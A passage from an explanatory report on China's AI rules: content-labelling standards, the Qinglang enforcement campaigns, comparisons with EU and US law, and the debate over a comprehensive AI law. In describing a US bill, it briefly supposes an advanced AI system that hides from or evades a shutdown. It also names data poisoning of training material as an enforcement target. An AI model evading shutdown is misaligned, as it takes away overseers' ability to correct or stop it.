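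The stronger prediction has not come true, because some Chinese companies have plainly kept close to the leaders. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of training near-frontier models at a fraction of the usual cost, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026).

That does not prove Toner and Chen wrong about the draft, because regulators later weakened the duties they had criticised. The White House also alleged that Chinese companies had copied abilities from American models through "distillation", which means training one model on another's answers. If so, some developers found a partial substitute for the data that Toner expected them to lack. Chen's point about cost is still plausible because the standard requires testing and filtering, but nobody has shown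 how much faster Chinese developers would have moved without it.

### Labels on AI content

Article 12 of the Measures requires providers to label generated content. The labelling measures of March 2025 and the mandatory standard GB 45438-2025, both in force since 1 September 2025, specify how. Luo's post on Inside Privacy (2025) distinguishes explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels, which are data embedded in the file. Providers must add explicit labels where content could mislead or confuse the public.

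Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates the standard, which gives the details. A text can carry a small raised "AI" at its beginning or end. A video needs a written notice that starts at the first frame and lasts at least two seconds. Audio needs a spoken notice or four tones (short, long, short, short) that spell "AI" in Morse code.

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a picture of a flooded street, 1,200 pixels wide and 1,600 high. The company must put words such as "AI-generated" at the edge or in a corner, in letters at least 5% as tall as the shorter side is long, which here means 60 pixels. In the file's metadata it writes the code 1, for AI-generated content, along with its own name or code and a unique number for the image. The user then posts the picture on a social platform, which has to sort it:

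- **Confirmed:** The platform finds the metadata. It tells viewers that the image is AI-generated and keeps the code 1.
- **Possible:** The metadata is gone, perhaps because the user posted a screenshot, but the user declares that AI made the picture. The platform says that it may be AI-generated and writes the code 2.
- **Suspected:** The platform finds no metadata and the user declares nothing, but the words in the corner are still visible or there are other signs of AI. The platform labels the picture as suspected AI content and writes the code 3.

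In all three cases the platform adds its own name and a number for the post. If the picture moves to another platform, the new platform's details replace the previous platform's. Investigators can identify the generator and the latest platform, but not any platforms in between.

A dishonest user can defeat the system by taking a screenshot, cropping out the corner and declaring nothing. If the platform notices no other signs, the picture appears without a label. The platform has probably broken no rule, because the system does not require it to detect AI content. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's network technology bureau, defended this choice in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026), writing that the regulators had considered what smaller platforms could afford. For the same reason, they made digital watermarks optional,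 although a watermark hidden in the picture can be harder to remove than metadata.

Yu reported that in the first four months the main AI services, including Doubao and DeepSeek, had labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content, and large social platforms had added notices to more than 220 million. In a survey by TC260's secretariat one month after the rules took effect, 76.4% of respondents had noticed more labels and 60% found them useful, though the secretariat has a stake in the result. Yu also wrote that the labels had left less room for false information, but the totals are not evidence of this, because they don't count the AI content that still circulates without a label.

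### The Qinglang campaigns

The CAC enforces many of these duties through campaigns called "Qinglang", or "clear and bright", in which local offices and platforms focus on chosen problems for a few months. The first campaign against AI misuse began in April 2025. China Daily (2025) described two phases, the first against illegal AI products and missing labels, and the second against impersonation, rumours and pornography. The Next Web reported that during the first phase, Shanghai's regulator penalised three apps that had launched without the required filing, and Zhejiang's regulator had a face-swapping app removed from app stores.

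The 2026 campaign was broader. It began at the end of April and was to last four months, according to *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. The table's figures, most of them rounded, come from MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025), TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) and two notices that Xinhua republished, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) on the first phase of the 2026 campaign and *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) on the second.

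| Campaign | Items removed | Accounts penalised | AI products, sites and apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first phase | 960,000 | 3,700 | 3,500 |
| February 2026, unlabelled AI content | 543,000 | 13,421 | Not given |
| 2026, first phase | 6 million | 26,000 | 14,000 |
| 2026, second phase | 5.61 million | 49,000 | 2,400 |

The first phase of 2026 removed about six times as many items as the first phase of 2025. The increase could be due to more abuse, more AI content of every kind or regulators working harder, and the totals do not distinguish between these causes. The targets had also changed, and in 2026 they included "data poisoning", the planting of false or harmful material for AI systems to absorb.

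The second-phase cases show that officials interpret misuse broadly. Some involved deception, such as invented disaster scenes or the cloned faces of celebrities, while others involved taste and ideology. Regulators penalised accounts that had used AI to rewrite classic novels such as *Journey to the West* with absurd plots, under a heading that called such work "digital swill". A label would not have prevented these penalties, because regulators objected to the videos' content.

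Large platforms have faced milder treatment, at least in public. In April 2026 regulators punished three of them for labelling failures, using measures such as inquiries, correction orders and warnings, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). The campaigns also press companies to police themselves. Huawei's app store now checks whether AI apps have the required filing and labels, and DeepSeek added software to detect manipulated samples in its training data. Regulators have also started to act directly against datasets, but on a small scale. They took down nine open-source datasets in the first phase of the 2026 campaign.

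## How China's system differs from the EU and US approaches, and whether one AI law will replace it

Luo's texts on AI seldom compare China with other countries, and none compares its rules point by point with the EU AI Act or American law. In the DigiChina forum of April 2023, Luo and Dan wrote that the draft rules on generative AI reflected the Chinese government's wish to create "its own governance model" for new technologies. They wrote that governments everywhere were debating some of the draft's subjects, namely data protection, discrimination, bias and the quality of training data, while content moderation, security assessments and algorithmic transparency were of particular concern to Beijing. Of these last three, only content moderation still sets China clearly apart, because the EU now requires developers to document their models and American officials examine some models before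 release.

Luo and Dan also compared a provider that handles personal information to a "data controller" under the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. A controller decides why and how personal data are used and is responsible for that use. In their Law360 article, they ask whether the Generative AI Measures place a heavier burden on high-risk services. They answer that the Measures "do not define high-risk AI systems" but impose additional duties on public-opinion services. They do not mention the EU AI Act, but "high-risk" is its central category, so this is the closest they come to comparing the Measures with the Act.

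In their February 2024 overview, Zhang and Luo discuss American policy mainly in terms of export controls on advanced chips. Covington's April 2024 post covered China's neighbours, most of which then relied on voluntary guidance for AI. Luo compares legal systems more directly when writing about data protection, where China and the EU both had a general statute. Her IAPP profile lists one article on China's Personal Information Protection Law and the GDPR, and another on the standard contracts that China and the EU prescribe for sending data abroad.

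### One act or many rules

The EU AI Act is a single regulation that applies directly in every member state. It bans a few practices, sets detailed duties for high-risk uses, requires openness about chatbots and synthetic media, and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The EU amended it in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards behind them were late. The main dates are now:

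| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties, with a short grace period for marking content from systems already on the market |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
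| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products already under EU safety law, such as toys and lifts |

The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. China's Generative AI Measures have been in force since August 2023, so China has more experience applying its rules, although the EU's law is broader.

The United States has no general federal AI statute, and much of its AI law comes from the states. *2026全球AI立法大变局* (刘 and 李, 2026) counts more than 20 states with dedicated AI laws and more than 1,500 bills before state legislatures in 2026. In March the White House published a framework that called for uniform federal rules but opposed a new AI regulator. Like China, the US therefore has many separate rules, but most of China's come from the CAC and its partner agencies, while American states write theirs independently and sometimes against the wishes of the White House.

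Matt Sheehan set out the case for and against China's method in the DigiChina forum. He calls it "vertical", because each regulation targets one application or a small group of them, and calls the EU's act "horizontal", because it covers most uses of the technology. Vertical rules can be precise. A regulator worried about deepfakes can require labels on them without deciding what a medical AI or a translation tool should do. The regulator can also reuse its tools, as the CAC did with algorithm filing. But officials have to write another regulation whenever the technology or its use changes, which Sheehan compares to a game of whack-a-mole.

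Events since 2023 support both halves of this argument. Chinese agencies have added rules on labelling and AI companions, and Legal 500 reports 2026 rules on AI agents and a draft on digital virtual humans. The agencies could write the companion rules quickly because they already had a procedure for security assessments. But each addition can leave companies with more sets of rules to follow for the same product. A companion app with a synthetic face could fall under the rules on deep synthesis, generative AI, labelling and companions, and later under those on virtual humans.

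But a horizontal act also has to be updated. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one during the negotiations, which overlapped with the arrival of ChatGPT, and then had to amend the Act before its main duties had begun. The CAC can respond faster because it does not need a vote in parliament. The European method has the advantage of covering uses that no official has yet written a specific rule for, while in China such uses fall under the general laws on data and networks.

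### What triggers the duties

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers questions from anyone who signs up, and a tool that employers use internally to rank job applicants.

China regulates the chatbot more heavily than the ranking tool. The chatbot needs an assessment and a filing because it is open to the public and could influence opinion. The Generative AI Measures probably do not cover the ranking tool, because the public never uses it, but the law on personal information still applies. The EU places more requirements on the ranking tool, which is high-risk because it can determine who gets a job. From December 2027 its developer will need a risk management system, technical documentation, human oversight and data quality checks. The chatbot's operator mainly has to tell users that they are dealing with a machine.

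The Chinese trigger depends on a service's audience and potential influence, and the European one mostly on its intended use. A trigger can also depend on the model's capability. California's SB 53, a 2025 law in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That threshold is a rough substitute for capability, because models trained with more computing power can usually do more. The largest of these developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. In the example, neither product falls under this law unless the company also trains its own very large model.

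These triggers overlap in places. The EU also uses computing power, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Act's high-risk list includes AI intended to influence elections, which is the nearest European equivalent to China's concern with public opinion. But the European category depends on what the system is for, while a Chinese service can qualify just by having the capacity to mobilise people. China's 2026 ethics rules single out highly autonomous systems where safety or health is at stake, much as a risk-based law would.

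American states also write vertical rules. California's SB 243, on companion chatbots, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors at least every three hours to take a break. China's two-hourly notice in companion apps is similar but also covers adults. California's approach to companion chatbots is closer to the CAC's than to that of the EU AI Act.

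### What happens before launch

China has the most demanding procedure for an ordinary chatbot, since officials test the chatbot and can refuse it a filing number. The EU AI Act requires no official approval for such a product. Even for most of the listed high-risk uses, the developer will assess the system itself, declare that it complies and register it in an EU database. Outside bodies will assess some biometric systems and some products that already need independent safety checks. A developer whose general-purpose model crosses the EU's computing threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and test the model for serious risks, but does not have to wait for permission.

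The EU gives more help than China does to companies that build on someone else's model. Helen Toner noted in the DigiChina forum that European policymakers had puzzled for months over how to share responsibility between a model's supplier and its clients. The EU eventually divided the duties, and Article 53 of its AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give technical information to those who build on it. A Chinese firm that uses an American model has to obtain this information by contract.

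American practice has moved closer to China's in that the government now has a role in the release of advanced models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) that licensing now exists in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

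The argument is convincing about the pressure on companies. A developer that has watched the government force a competitor's models off the market is unlikely to treat the next request for access as optional. In that respect, the American framework resembles China's filing system. But the American framework concerns a small number of very advanced models, while China's system also covers ordinary chatbots.

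Companies can also find out more in advance about China's review than about the American one. A Chinese developer can read the standard that sets the pass marks, a local guide to the steps and the CAC's lists of cleared services. In November 2026 The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that American officials were withholding details of their testing framework. Companies may therefore find it harder to prepare for the American review, even though far fewer of them face it.

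### Which harms the rules are meant to prevent

Much of the difference in procedure comes from what each government wants to prevent. China's test for generative AI puts threats to the political order first. The EU AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so its high-risk list concentrates on decisions that can deprive a person of a job, a loan or asylum. Neither the Act nor SB 53 contains anything like the Chinese test questions on the political system, and an American law that required a chatbot to refuse to give political opinions would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. A July 2025 executive order did tell federal agencies to buy only language models that met its standard of ideological neutrality, but it does not restrict what companies may offer the public.

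American lawmakers have paid more attention to extreme accidents and misuse. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 bill described by 刘 and 李, would go further by letting the homeland security secretary order a company to restrict or shut down an advanced system that had killed at least ten people, caused more than $100 million in direct losses, or hidden from or evaded a shutdown. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

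China's binding rules devote little space to dangers such as loss of human control or help with weapons. A company that wants a filing number has to show how its chatbot answers questions about Chinese history, but not whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. Chinese officials do address these dangers in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the committee updated in September 2025, but the framework is not legally binding, according to Legal 500.

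### The plan for a comprehensive AI law

China has planned a general AI statute since June 2023, when the State Council's yearly legislative plan listed a draft for submission to the legislature. Zhang and Luo expected such a law to integrate the existing rules, but considered the timeline uncertain. They were right to be cautious, as the official plans show:

| Year | Place of AI in the legislative plans |
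|---|---|
| 2023 | The State Council lists a draft AI law |
| 2024 | The State Council lists the draft again |
| 2025 | The legislature lists work on AI, now under the heading of its "healthy development" |
| 2026 | The State Council promises to speed up "comprehensive legislation"; the legislature lists AI projects for research and drafting |

The legal guide Chambers describes the change of wording as a pivot away from a standalone law. The State Council partly reversed that change in its 2026 plan, which states, in National Law Review's translation, that "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence will be accelerated". The Chinese phrase could mean one statute or several. The legislature's plan for the same year is more cautious. As quoted in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), it states that the responsible bodies should proceed with research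 and drafting, and that the legislature will review the results as circumstances permit.

Officials have nevertheless continued to work towards a comprehensive AI law. In May 2026 a vice justice minister put comprehensive AI legislation on the ministry's agenda, according to MLex's *China's justice ministry, top court step up AI legislative push* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, promised faster work on a "basic and comprehensive" law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported. Wang also promised separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Under that plan, a general law would sit above the narrow rules rather than replace them.

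No official draft of a national AI law is public. Legal 500 found none by mid-2026, and Caixin confirmed in November that China still had no such law. Two days after Caixin's report, the legislature's standing committee closed a session in which it adopted laws on corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). It also ratified the agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, even though China had no national AI law of its own.

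### What scholars have proposed

Scholars have published their own drafts, which have no legal force but show what a law might contain. DigiChina's *Forum* (August 2023) discussed an early expert proposal. Legal 500 describes two of the best-known drafts. The Model Artificial Intelligence Law, from a group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would create a dedicated AI regulator and require licences for high-risk activities. Scholars at China University of Political Science and Law propose a law based on levels of risk, with stricter control of advanced systems and fuller rules on liability. Either draft would bring China closer to the EU's categories, though the first would go further than the EU by requiring licences.

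A newer draft AI law, published by Zhejiang University in October 2026, addresses the overlapping requirements that Zhang and Luo complained about in 2024. Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026) said it responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and the burden on smaller firms. If the official draft took the same approach, the law's removal of existing requirements could matter more than any new duties.

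### Why China continues with narrow rules

Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defended the gradual approach in the Legal Daily interview, arguing that narrow rules have already solved practical problems. Zhi also said that industries use AI so differently that a single law for all of them might contain little but general principles. Meanwhile, lawmakers can learn from court cases, local laws and pilot schemes before writing a national statute. Zhi would wait until they understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how well the current rules work.

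The argument about experience is the strongest, because China is now gaining some of that experience. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), published in Outlook, a magazine of the state news agency, describes local AI laws as preparation for later national rules. The condition that lawmakers should first understand how AI develops is harder to accept, because the technology changes so quickly that this reasoning could justify waiting indefinitely. Experts quoted in Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) acknowledge that regulators cannot foresee the risks early on, but that intervention has become expensive by the time the risks are clear. The newspaper reports an initial consensus among scholars that China should not expect to write one comprehensive law in a single step, but should not leave AI unregulated either.

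Delaying a single AI law leaves China's generative AI rules with less legal authority. Zeng Lin, a lawyer quoted in the same article, points out that the Generative AI Measures rank only as agency rules. A court can use them to judge how careful a provider should have been, but it cannot use them directly to decide who owns a copyright or whether someone has infringed it. The Supreme People's Court has tried to fill part of the gap with a 24-article opinion on AI disputes, issued on 7 September 2026. According to Beijing News's *最高法为AI划红线* (2026), the court ties liability to a company's ability to control the risk. A provider does not have to predict and block every infringing answer, but it must act once the rights holder notifies it.

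The court's standard is milder than Article 9 of the Measures, which makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content. The two can coexist because the court's opinion applies to lawsuits between private parties, while the Measures set out a company's duties to the regulator. A chatbot company could therefore defeat a claim for damages and still receive a correction order from the CAC over the same answer. A comprehensive law could bring these standards together, which neither the court nor the CAC can do alone.

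A single AI law is much less likely to abolish the clearance procedure. Zhi wants algorithm filing, transparency duties and security assessments to move from agency rules into higher-ranking law when the time is right, to give them more authority. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) repeated that proposal in its English excerpts from the interview. Dai Xin of Peking University, the other scholar interviewed, wants the law to focus on the overall framework, including which body decides what and by which procedure. Such a law might reduce the number of agencies that a company with a public chatbot has to deal with, but the company would still have to pass the CAC's tests before launch.
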